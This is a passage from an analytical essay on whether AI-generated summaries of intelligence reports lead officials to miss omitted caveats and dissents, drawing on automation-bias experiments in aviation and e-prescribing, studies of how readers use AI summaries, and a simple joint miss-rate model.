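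Any such test would need people to apply Directive 203, which they don't do very consistently. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people score 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems, using a slightly simplified version of a rubric that ODNI's evaluators use. The criteria included how well a report described its sources, expressed uncertainty and analysed alternatives. The raters trained for two hours and practised until they seemed to agree on what the criteria meant.

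The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when raters give the same report similar scores. For a single rater it was 0.366, which counts as poor. Averaging scores raised it to 0.608 with three raters, 0.768 with six and 0.897 with all 15. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters per report. Dropping the criterion on visual information improved reliability almost as much as doubling the number of raters.

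These raters were humanities postgraduates, so professional evaluators might do better. But the problems were self-contained and simpler than real ones, and the researchers expect real reports to be harder to score. An agency that has one officer grade summaries for compliance with the directive should put little trust in small differences between models' scores.

People should agree more often on whether a summary states a particular caveat than on how to grade a whole report, because the question is much narrower. They will find it harder to agree on which caveats to check for. Two clinicians who marked important omissions for Bedi and colleagues had an agreement score of 0.85 on hospital stays, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.72 on consultations. If two or three analysts listed caveats independently, and the final list kept any item that at least one of them considered serious, the list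 would be longer but less dependent on one person's judgement.

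## Missed alarms in experiments on automated monitoring

An official whose summary contains no warning may assume that the full report contains none either. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured a related mistake in pilots, students and clinicians who depend on automated aids to alert them to problems. *Automation bias* means using an aid's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it more broadly as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system.

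Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a missed-alarm error, which the psychological literature calls an "omission error", a person fails to respond because the aid gave no signal. In a *wrong-instruction error*, which the literature calls a "commission error", a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid even though other information contradicts it. The two need to be counted separately because a remedy for one may not reduce the other.

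### A flight simulation with and without an aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known comparison in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Their most demanding task was using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events in all. If a student ignored a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds.

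Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. It was right about 88 events, failed to announce six and was wrong about six. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. These instruments stayed on the screen throughout, so an attentive student could have caught every failure. The other half had the same instruments but no aid.

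| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Correct responses, of the 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Correct responses, of all 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Aviation Today's account of the published paper gives the same 41% and 3%. Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on the silent events as 65%, but her averages imply 59%.

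The aid modestly improved overall performance. Aided students gave about eleven more correct responses on the events it got right, but about two fewer on the events where it was silent and about four fewer on those where it gave wrong instructions, for a net gain of about five. This total weights all events equally. If each event on which the aid failed had mattered 1.8 times as much as each one it got right, the advantage would have disappeared.

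For the 3% figure, Skitka counted any response to a silent event, even an incorrect one, as a sign that the student had noticed it, whereas the second row of the table counts only correct responses. This may be why the unaided students seem so much better on those six events than on the other 88, although they had no prompts for any of them. Skitka scored both groups the same way, so it is still fair to compare the 3% with the 41%.

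The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it guessed on average that it had announced only 81%. They still missed two in five of the events it didn't announce, so overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain the gap. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44), but that analysis included only 39 students, so the strength of the link is uncertain.

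Wrong instructions misled the students even more often than missed alarms did. The students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

### Constant and variable reliability

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had already shown in 1993 that the pattern of an aid's failures matters. Their participants did a tracking task and managed a simulated fuel supply while an automated system monitored the engines for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction it missed. The system's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25% for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

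People caught roughly a third of the malfunctions their automated system missed when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability varied. The variable system's average reliability was 72%, between the two constant levels, so average reliability can't explain the difference. More likely, people come to trust a system that behaves the same way for a long time, while noticeable drops in reliability every ten minutes keep them checking.

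In a second experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh removed the other tasks. When people only had to monitor the engines, they caught nearly all the malfunctions, even when the automation's reliability was constant. They could therefore see the failures, and missed them mostly when they had other tasks to do.

This result led many researchers to think that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks at once. Later experiments also found it in some single tasks, such as prescribing medicine, especially when it takes effort to check whether the aid is right.

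### Missing warnings in electronic prescribing

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed medicines for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Every case contained one medicine that was clearly unsafe for the patient, and in one case it could have been lethal. The students could look up any medicine in a standard drug reference at any time.

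In three of the nine cases the system gave no alerts, and the students knew this. In three it correctly warned them about the unsafe medicine. In the other three it gave no warning about the unsafe medicine but warned them about a safe one. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the alerts against the drug reference.

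| What the system did | Cases in which the student missed the unsafe medicine |
|---|---|
| No alerts of any kind | 49.1% |
| Correct alert | 8.3% |
| No alert about the unsafe medicine, false alert about a safe one | 77.8% |

The students did much worse with a faulty system than with none. However, the missing alerts may not fully explain the 77.8%. Every case with a missing alert also had a false one, and a student who had just dealt with an alert may have assumed that it had flagged the only problem. A cleaner test would have included cases in which the system was on but gave no alerts.

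False alerts also misled students, who failed to prescribe the safe medicine in 64.3% of cases with a false alert, compared with 7.4% of cases without alerts.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how good an aid has to be before it does more good than harm. Let *G* be the fall in the miss rate when the aid gives a correct warning, *L* the rise when it wrongly stays silent, and *q* the share of problems it signals. The aid reduces the total number of missed problems if *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, which means that

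*q* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*)

In the prescribing experiment, *G* was 40.8 points and *L* was 28.7, so the aid would have to signal more than 41% of the unsafe medicines. In the flight simulation, *G* was about 13 points and *L* about 38, which raises the threshold to 75%. The thresholds differ mainly because unaided medical students missed half the errors, so a correct alert could help them a lot, while the unaided flyers had little room to improve. The estimate is crude because it assumes that people check equally often whatever the aid's quality. Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that they don't, and that more accurate automation makes them less likely to catch its failures.

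Neither interruptions nor more complicated cases changed the rate of missed-alarm errors. The complicated cases had 17 pieces of information instead of six, and eight medicines instead of three. But students without alerts didn't find these cases significantly harder, so the added complexity may have been too small to test its effect. The participants were also inexperienced, and no real patient was at risk. Lyell and colleagues therefore warn against treating their percentages as rates for working doctors.

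### Professional pilots

Experience with automation does not prevent these errors. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, professional pilots, all used to highly automated cockpits, flew simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. The pilots missed roughly half of the failures that triggered no warning.

The pilots also acted on false warnings. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a warning display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would accompany a real fire. Almost all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, although they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

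Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" seeing cues that they expected but that had never appeared. Asking people whether they checked an automated aid can therefore mislead researchers, because a pilot may sincerely report that she confirmed a warning against other instruments when she did not. Records of where people looked or what they opened are better evidence than their own accounts.

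### A second person, training and accountability

Two people should miss less than one if they miss things independently. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs. The task was much like the earlier simulation, with six silent events and six wrong instructions over four flights. In each pair, one student flew the aircraft and pressed the buttons. The other helped monitor the instruments while working through multiplication problems.

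On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six silent events, or 31%, and the number of people in a crew made no significant difference. If two people each missed 31% of the events independently, both would miss about 10% of them (0.31 × 0.31). The pairs missed far more than that. Each student may have expected the other to watch the gauges, or the same events may have been hard for everyone to notice. The co-pilots' arithmetic must also have taken some of their attention, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from a second person with nothing else to do.

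The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and others learned that they had to. A third group learned about automation bias, including both types of error and how to prevent them. Half the students in each group also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
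|---|---|
| Students may check the aid | 3.84 |
| Students must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Students learn about automation bias and must check the aid | 2.59 |

Only the training about automation bias significantly reduced wrong-instruction errors. Neither the order to check nor the "Verify" prompt made a clear difference, and nothing in the experiment reduced missed-alarm errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in the published version.

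Most of these measures failed to help with silent events, which isn't surprising. An order to verify every instruction has no effect when there is no instruction, and the prompt appeared only when the aid had already announced something. The failure of the training about automation bias is more informative, because that training explicitly told students to watch the instruments even without a prompt. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives people a definite moment at which to remember their training. To catch a silent failure, they have to keep looking throughout the flight, even when nothing seems to call for it.

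The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for how they used the automation, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers looked for this link only after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

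In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer errors of both omission and commission when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring task in which it helped to show users ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score, but it didn't help to stress that they were responsible for the final decision. The effect of accountability probably depends on what people expect to have to explain. Someone who will have to justify a particular decision has a reason to look at the evidence for it, but a general reminder of responsibility may not give them that reason.

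### Compliance and reliance

The different effects of training make more sense if people trust a warning system in two ways. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes *compliance*, acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, staying calm and taking no precautions while it is silent. Too much compliance leads to wrong-instruction errors, and too much reliance to missed-alarm errors. Meyer had suggested the distinction earlier, in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), an experiment in which people used warnings poorly whether or not the warnings were valid.

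How far each kind of trust is justified depends on a different probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that an alarm monitors a machine for 1,000 hours, and that the machine has a fault in 50 of them:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No fault | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The *positive predictive value* is the chance that there is a fault when the alarm sounds, here 45 ÷ 140, or 32%. The *negative predictive value* is the chance that there is no fault when the alarm is silent, here 855 ÷ 860, or 99.4%. An ideal operator would base her compliance only on the positive value and her reliance only on the negative one. With this alarm, she would check before acting on a warning but seldom worry when it was silent.

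When faults are rare, the negative predictive value is a poor measure of how many faults the alarm misses. If this alarm missed 15 of the 50 faults instead of five, the number of missed faults would triple, but its silence would still be correct 98.3% of the time, down from 99.4%.

False alarms and misses have overlapping effects on people's trust in an aid, although in theory false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. In a 2007 experiment by Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley, 32 students did a tracking task while an aid helped them monitor a system. Misses reduced only the students' reliance on the aid's silence. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more. In 2009 Stephen Rice found a more symmetrical pattern when people used an aid to search aerial photographs for weapons. Each type of error mainly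 affected the kind of trust that theory predicts, but also had a smaller effect on the other kind.

One explanation for the asymmetry is that false alarms are easier to notice. Anyone who investigates a false alarm discovers the mistake, but someone who never notices a missed fault has no reason to trust the aid less. Rice and McCarley (2011) found support for this when the asymmetry shrank after they stopped showing false alarms as explicit messages. If the explanation is right, operators who rely too much on the aid's silence may find the habit hard to unlearn. Unless something else reveals the missed faults, they will see false alarms and correct warnings but learn of very few misses, and so will underestimate how often the aid misses faults.

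### The explanation from attention

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that attention links automation bias with *complacency*, the older name for poor monitoring of automated systems. On their account, a person's attention is limited, so if an aid seems dependable, she gives less of it to the raw information and more to her other tasks. This habit strengthens as long as nothing visibly goes wrong. If she notices a failure, she starts checking again, at least for a while. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both novices and experts are prone to these errors, and that neither working in teams nor simple practice or instructions prevents them.

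The account fits the 1993 experiments well, since people missed malfunctions when they had other tasks and caught them when they didn't. Another of Skitka's experiments also supports it. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer indicated a fire in one engine and the gauges indicated a fire in the other. The students chose between the two sources 18 times, each time knowing exactly how reliable both were. They showed no general preference for the computer and mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. Since the students used contrary information sensibly when it was in front of them, participants in the simulator had probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than looked and decided to believe the computer. The scenario involved wrong instructions rather than missing alerts, but a failure to look would explain missed-alarm errors even more simply.

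Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which participants followed wrong advice even though they had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". On Parasuraman and Manzey's account, this can happen when a person looks at a display without giving it enough thought to notice a conflict. A record of what someone opened therefore shows only that they had the chance to notice a problem.

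The 1999 simulation fits this explanation less well. If aided students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than the unaided students, but their tracking was not significantly better. They also rated the work as equally difficult and reported just as much effort. They may have used their attention to read the aid's messages, or they may have let it wander. The researchers did not record where the students looked, so the experiment can't show which happened.

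### Whether rare checking is a mistake

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed event does not prove a person was complacent. Nobody can watch every instrument at every moment. If an aid is highly reliable and other tasks need attention, the best strategy is to check the instruments rarely, and anyone who follows it will sometimes miss a failure. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often an ideal operator would check, then show that people check less often.

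When the invented alarm above is silent, the chance of a fault in any given hour is 5 in 860, or 0.6%. Suppose that a check always finds a fault if there is one, and takes attention worth one point. If finding a fault is worth 50 points, a check gains 0.3 points on average, which is less than the attention is worth, so the operator should leave the gauges alone and accept that she may miss a fault. If finding a fault is worth 500 points, the average gain is 2.9 points, so she should check every time, and missing a fault because she didn't check would be an error.

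Much of the early evidence is open to this objection. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh counted missed malfunctions but did not calculate an ideal rate of checking. Their participants may have reasonably judged that the tracking task deserved more of their time. But this does not as easily explain the difference between the constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups. People with the constant 56.25% system had more unannounced malfunctions to catch than those with the variable system, so an ideal operator would have checked the constant system at least as often.

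The objection is weaker for the 1999 simulation. The unaided students missed only 3% of the six critical events and tracked the target about as well as the aided ones, so regularly checking the gauges seems to have interfered little with their main task. The aided students checked less and so missed about two of the six events, without tracking measurably better. They might still have saved mental effort that the questionnaire didn't detect, and with no stated penalty for a missed gauge, they had little reason to make that effort.

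In the prescribing experiment, checking so rarely is even harder to justify. The students had no competing task apart from an occasional interruption, they could open the drug reference with one click, and most of the errors could have seriously harmed a real patient. They also knew that the alerts sometimes failed. Poor knowledge could explain why they didn't catch the unsafe medicine, as it often did when they had no alerts, but it cannot explain why they missed so many more errors when the system was on.

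Moray and Inagaki's standard is demanding because it requires knowing how serious each missed problem would be and how much time and effort each check takes. Researchers can set both in a simulator, but people doing ordinary work have to guess them. They also have to guess how often the aid misses problems, from experience in which most of its misses were never discovered.

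## How far a silent summary resembles a silent alarm

An official with a five-sentence summary and a student pilot with an automated aid can make the same mistake. Each may assume that there is nothing more to know because the aid has mentioned nothing more. As an argument, the likeness has four steps:

1. The aid is usually right.
2. Its user therefore treats its silence as evidence that nothing is wrong.
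3. Looking for oneself takes effort, so the user seldom does it.
4. The user misses much of what the aid misses.

Monitoring experiments give each step some support for alarms. The evidence for summaries is patchier.

### The argument applied to summaries

Summaries are usually right about what they state. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used a language model to judge 41,331 summaries that three web browsers generated from 13,777 news articles. The articles fully supported 82.8% of the summaries' sentences. Another 14.7% contained something the judge could not verify, and the remaining 2.5% or so contradicted the article. In a closer look at 90 summaries, most inaccuracies were loose wording or added background, and few were pure invention.

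But these figures measure faithfulness, not coverage. The aid in the flight simulation had a good record partly because it announced 94% of events, so the students had some evidence of how far they could rely on its silence. An official who finds over several months that her summaries are accurate has learned very little about what they omit, though she may well trust them to be complete too.

How far a reader can trust silence depends on how common the problem is. In the invented example of an alarm that monitors a machine for 1,000 hours, the alarm is silent for 860 hours, and the machine has a fault in five of those, or 0.6%. Caveats are much more common than machine faults, because Directive 203 requires analysts to include them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of 100 reports contain a serious dissent and that a model omits 30% of these dissents. Then 42 summaries mention a dissent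 and 58 do not, but 18 of those 58 come from reports that contain one. A report whose summary mentions no dissent therefore has a 31% chance of containing one. An official who took the summary's silence to mean there was no dissent would be wrong about fifty times as often as an operator who took the alarm's silence to mean there was no fault.

It is uncertain whether readers make this inference. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) predicts from the automation-bias literature that clinicians won't recover a finding a model omitted, but it does not test this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, says it is plausible that fluent text makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

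The point about effort applies more strongly to summaries than to alarms, because a pilot can check a gauge at a glance, while the official would need about two hours to read the specimen's 60 pages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra work, even though it was in front of them.

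### Do readers open the source?

Most of the recent evidence comes from search engines and chatbots. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a month of browsing data from 900 people in the United States. When a results page had an AI summary at the top, they clicked one of its cited sources in 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The data are observational, and Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions that need no further reading.

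Chatbot users did somewhat better at checking references in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026). ChatGPT's users checked the most, hovering over about 22% of references and clicking on about 12%. Satisfaction was high for most systems, and participants often agreed with an answer without looking at any reference. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 users of a social science search engine rarely expanded the summaries. They clicked on slightly fewer results when summaries were available, but the difference could be due to chance.

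The best counterevidence is a randomized experiment with 37,561 readers of *The Washington Post* in October and November 2024. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary search results with the same results below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. The share of searches followed by a click on an ordinary result fell by 21 percentage points, while clicks on cited articles rose by 14, so readers opened fewer articles per search. But readers with AI answers searched 29% more often and opened 6% more articles per person. A summary can therefore lead people to read more of the underlying material.

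Lee and colleagues point out that a reader may open an article for more detail, to verify a claim or to fill a gap, so opening it doesn't show that the reader was checking the summary. They also warn that AI answers may omit qualifications, but they did not measure this. And a news article takes minutes to read, so their result is weak evidence of what an official would do with a 60-page report.

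Even readers who open the source may not find what the summary left out. Fox and colleagues collected published figures on how often people catch errors. In one study, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of factual errors. Twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words, but a missing word often makes its sentence read oddly, unlike a missing caveat. In the trial by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who had the record beside them and were looking for omissions found half. An official reading a summary to learn about missiles would probably find fewer, because she is not looking for omissions.

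Some readers don't realize they are relying on a machine's summary. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment with 2,004 people, found that readers' attitudes moved towards the stance of the AI summary above their search results. Some of them later reported seeing no AI summary.

Very few studies directly test whether people notice omissions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, which makes it one of the closer studies to national security work. But it measured only how often people switched to a wrong answer that an AI recommended. Participants always saw a recommendation, so the study could not show what they missed when the AI gave none. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given people a summary that left out a known caveat, let them check the source, and recorded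 whether they found the caveat.

### Where the likeness breaks down

A pilot's gauges stay in view when an alarm is silent, but a summary is read in place of its source. The students in the flight simulation caught 59% of the events on which their aid was silent. The medical students, who could open a drug reference with one click, caught only 22% of the unsafe medicines that the system failed to flag. Their task was also much harder, so the difference does not show how much the extra click mattered. Still, an official cannot notice omitted material by chance while the report is closed. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that even the full report is incomplete, because the alternatives analysts considered and the source biases they weighed usually do not accompany the finished document. An official who opens the report can therefore find (D), the dissent on page 52,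 but not a doubt that the analysts never wrote down.

Researchers can score a response to an alarm because they define the events in advance, but a report has no agreed list of what a summary should keep. When two doctors reviewed possible omissions for Lin and colleagues, both confirmed only half of the omissions that at least one of them confirmed. Results also depend on the instructions given to reviewers. *One note in three* (Fox and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial systems that write clinical notes, found that the share of notes with something worth reporting ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on how the instructions defined what was worth reporting. A supplier's omission rate therefore means little without the list and the instructions behind it. Omissions aren't just a matter of taste, though. Lin and colleagues' doctors agreed on at least one meaningful omission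 in 24 of the 25 summaries they reviewed.

An alarm either sounds or stays silent, but a summary always contains something, and it can mention a topic without its caveat. The specimen summary mentions the officer's report of an order but omits (B), that he heard of the order from a colleague. A reader who wondered about the sources would find a sentence about a source and might look no further. Partial omissions also seem harder for software to detect. When Fox and colleagues completely removed a fact from a clinical note, their fact-by-fact check flagged 21 of 62 notes. When a fragment of the fact remained, it flagged 6 of 36, about half the rate, though the numbers are small.

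The prescribing experiment may be a closer parallel than the flight simulation, because every missing warning came with a false one about a safe medicine. This closely resembles a summary that draws attention to the wrong thing.

People often discover a missed alarm later, when the engine fails or the patient falls ill, but they may never discover a lost caveat. If the missiles stay in their depot, the official has no reason to suspect the summary, because a judgement that they are "likely" to move leaves a 20 to 45% chance that they won't. If they do move, the missing dissent will look unimportant. She therefore learns almost nothing about omissions from events. However, the source report doesn't change, so an agency can still compare it with the summary a year later, whereas the gauge reading in the simulation returned to normal after ten seconds.

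Engineers can estimate an alarm's miss rate for a given machine and set of conditions, but a summary's omission rate varies with the document, the model and the request. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* reports that models with a narrow task omit safety-critical signals that they would otherwise mention, so an official who asks only about the missiles' range may lose more caveats than one who asks for a general summary. Tools that look for omissions are just as unstable. The single-prompt check flagged 6.2% of sound notes in Fox and colleagues' benchmark, but 44.2% of real notes in which auditors had found no fault. Some of the flags on real notes may have been correct, but nobody could have predicted the second rate from the first.

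An official can't see that one summary omits more than another, so this variation gives her no reason to become more careful. People did monitor an aid better when its reliability rose and fell, but they could see it fail.

### A joint miss rate

Whether a summary helps depends on the reader as well as the model. Let *o* be the chance that the summary omits an item, and *v* the chance that the reader then finds it elsewhere, whether in the report, in another document or from a colleague. She misses the item only if the summary omits it and she fails to find it:

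chance of missing the item = *o*(1 − *v*)

Let *m* be the chance that she would have missed it if she had read the report unaided. The summary helps with that item when *o*(1 − *v*) is below *m*. Here are two cases with invented values:

| | Main points | Caveats |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the summary omits the item (*o*) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Chance that the reader then finds it (*v*) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
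| Missed with the summary, *o*(1 − *v*) | 0.045 | 0.27 |
| Missed when reading unaided (*m*) | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The same summary cuts missed main points by 44% but more than triples missed caveats, and an average over all items can hide that increase. In a report with 30 main points and four caveats, an unaided reader would miss 2.72 items on average (34 × 0.08), including 0.32 caveats. With the summary, she would miss 2.43 items, made up of 1.35 main points and 1.08 caveats. A test that counted every item equally would therefore show the summary as an improvement.

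There is some evidence that AI summaries help readers learn main points. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people read about historical events and then took a test of factual knowledge. Readers of AI summaries scored significantly higher than readers of expert blog posts in one experiment and readers of Wikipedia articles in the other. Because the tests covered facts, they don't show whether readers also learned the qualifications.

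The value of 0.1 for *v* is not especially pessimistic. If a reader opened the source 12% of the time, as ChatGPT's users did with references, and found half of what was missing, as the clinicians did, *v* would be 0.06. Combining figures from different studies is crude, but it gives an idea of the scale. Even if *v* were 0.5, the reader would miss 15% of caveats, nearly twice as many as without the summary. She would have to find 73% of the omitted caveats to miss no more than she would without it.

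The value of *m* is much more open to dispute. A figure of 0.08 applies to someone who reads all 60 pages carefully, which many officials would not do. If an official would otherwise stop after the first page, her chance of missing (D) is close to 100%, and a summary that lowers it to 27% is a great improvement. With these values of *o* and *v*, the summary helps with caveats whenever she would have missed more than 27% of them on her own. This is the best argument for machine summaries. It fails for readers who would have read the full report if they had no summary, and an agency could find out how many such readers it has by recording who opens its reports before and after it introduces summaries.

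The formula also assumes that she notices everything in the summary. If she overlooked 2% of it, the miss rates would rise to 6.4% for main points and 28.4% for caveats, which would not change the comparison.

### Bias or reasonable delegation

A person can show automation bias only if she could have checked for herself. An official who receives only the summary, perhaps because she isn't cleared for the full report, hasn't neglected any check she could have made. Even an official who reads all 60 pages is delegating in Martin's sense, because she relies on the analysts' selection from material she will never see. It would be odd to call that a bias.

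Delegation can still be unreasonable. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat it as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as of a task. A staff officer who leaves out a dissent will have to explain the omission, and her next summary will probably be better. A model bears no such responsibility, so a person must. Hughes and colleagues assign it to the service that produces the assessment, which must evaluate the error rates of any AI it has used and take account of the limitations. This covers a summary inside the published report. If an official makes her own summary with an AI assistant after publication, it is unclear who is responsible for a missing dissent.

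She would also need some evidence that the delegate does this job well. She has it for main points but has almost none for caveats, because no agency has published a rate at which summaries omit them. Relying on a summary for caveats is better described as delegation without evidence than as automation bias, unless she also has access to the report.

If it is, Moray and Inagaki's objection to the monitoring studies applies, since it can be rational to check rarely when checking takes a lot of effort. Reading for two hours to check every summary would defeat the purpose of having one. But asking the assistant "Does any agency disagree with this judgement?" takes seconds, and large models are good at finding a passage when a question points to it. With a 31% chance of an unmentioned dissent, an official who plans to act on the summary has little excuse for not asking. It is harder to think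 of a short question that would bring up (C), the satellite images, although "What evidence counts against this?" might.

The standard should be higher for analysts. Pfaff considers assessing confidence and surfacing dissent central to their work, so an analyst who leaves these tasks to a summary has delegated a central part of the job. Researchers seem to hold each other to a similar standard. In a survey of 94 people for *GhostCite* (2026), 68% disagreed that it is acceptable to cite a paper based on an AI summary without reading the original, and 14% agreed.

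Analysts may also be less prone to automation bias than the usual participants in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. All four used experts working on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to take care. Expertise does not protect people completely, however. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced and from 80% to 20% among the least. This experiment tested responses to bad advice, and experts may differ less from novices when there is no advice to distrust.

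An agency could separate bias from delegation by giving three groups of analysts the specimen and the same amount of time. One group would have no summary, another a summary that included (C), and the third a summary that omitted it. All three groups could open the report, and software would record which pages they read. If the group with the incomplete summary found (C) less often than the group with no summary, the summary would have led them to miss available evidence, which is automation bias in the strict sense. A fourth group, given the incomplete summary but not the report, would also miss (C), but only because they had delegated the reading.

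### Which monitoring remedies carry over

Notices that AI can make mistakes are the closest equivalent to the "Verify" prompt in the flight simulation. The prompt did not help with silent failures, and there is little reason to expect more from a notice that looks the same under a good summary and a bad one.

Training might work better for summaries than it did for silent alarms, though nobody has tested this. A summary arrives at a definite moment, so an official could learn to ask the same two or three questions each time.

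A second reader who sees only the summary would not help, just as a second person in the cockpit did not. Someone who read the report independently would help, but that would take another two hours. A second model would take less time, but it is poor at spotting omissions, which matters most here. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models corrected answer keys that had either two wrong items added or two right ones removed. Two small Qwen models caught 71% and 86% of the additions but only 10% and 15% of the omissions. A larger one caught 37.5% of the omissions, but it also proposed an average of more than five additions to keys that were already complete. These are older models, and stronger reviewers with more information may do better.

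Asking people to commit themselves before they see the summary is more promising. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to decide before seeing it. An official can't judge a report she has not read, but she can write down what she would need to know before acting, such as how the main source got his information and whether recent imagery supports it. She would then notice if the summary did not include it. An analyst who has read the report can also list its main caveats from memory before opening the summary.

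The same paper reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easier than doing the task alone. Better citations follow this principle. In *Attribution Gradients* (2025), an interface that unfolded each citation in stages led readers to open more source papers than a standard chatbot did. But citations lead to passages the summary used, so they don't show readers what it omitted. Two participants with the standard chatbot asked it for contradictory evidence, which is closer to what an official would need.

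Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting AI-related information in layers, with technical detail available on request. This suits error rates better than it suits caveats, because an official will not request a dissent she doesn't know about. They also found that decision-makers trusted AI-enriched intelligence more when other sources corroborated it. That trust may be misplaced when a summary omits something, since a second source can confirm every sentence in the summary without revealing what is missing.

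Feedback carries over well from alarms to summaries, but an agency has to create it. The agency could check a few summaries against their reports each month and show readers what was missing, or circulate some summaries with deliberate omissions and reveal the omissions the same day. Readers would then see the aid fail, as people did in the monitoring experiment where the aid's reliability varied. The agency would have to keep deliberate omissions out of any summary that someone might act on.

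All of these measures are meant to raise *v*, which in the invented example would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.73. Lowering *o* is probably easier. Someone could list the report's caveats and attach any that the summary lacks. This would need to restore just over 70% of the omitted caveats to bring the miss rate down to the unaided reader's 8%. *One note in three* reports that the best automated check caught 58.9% of critical omissions in clinical notes. Even if every omission it flagged were restored, the miss rate would still be 11%.
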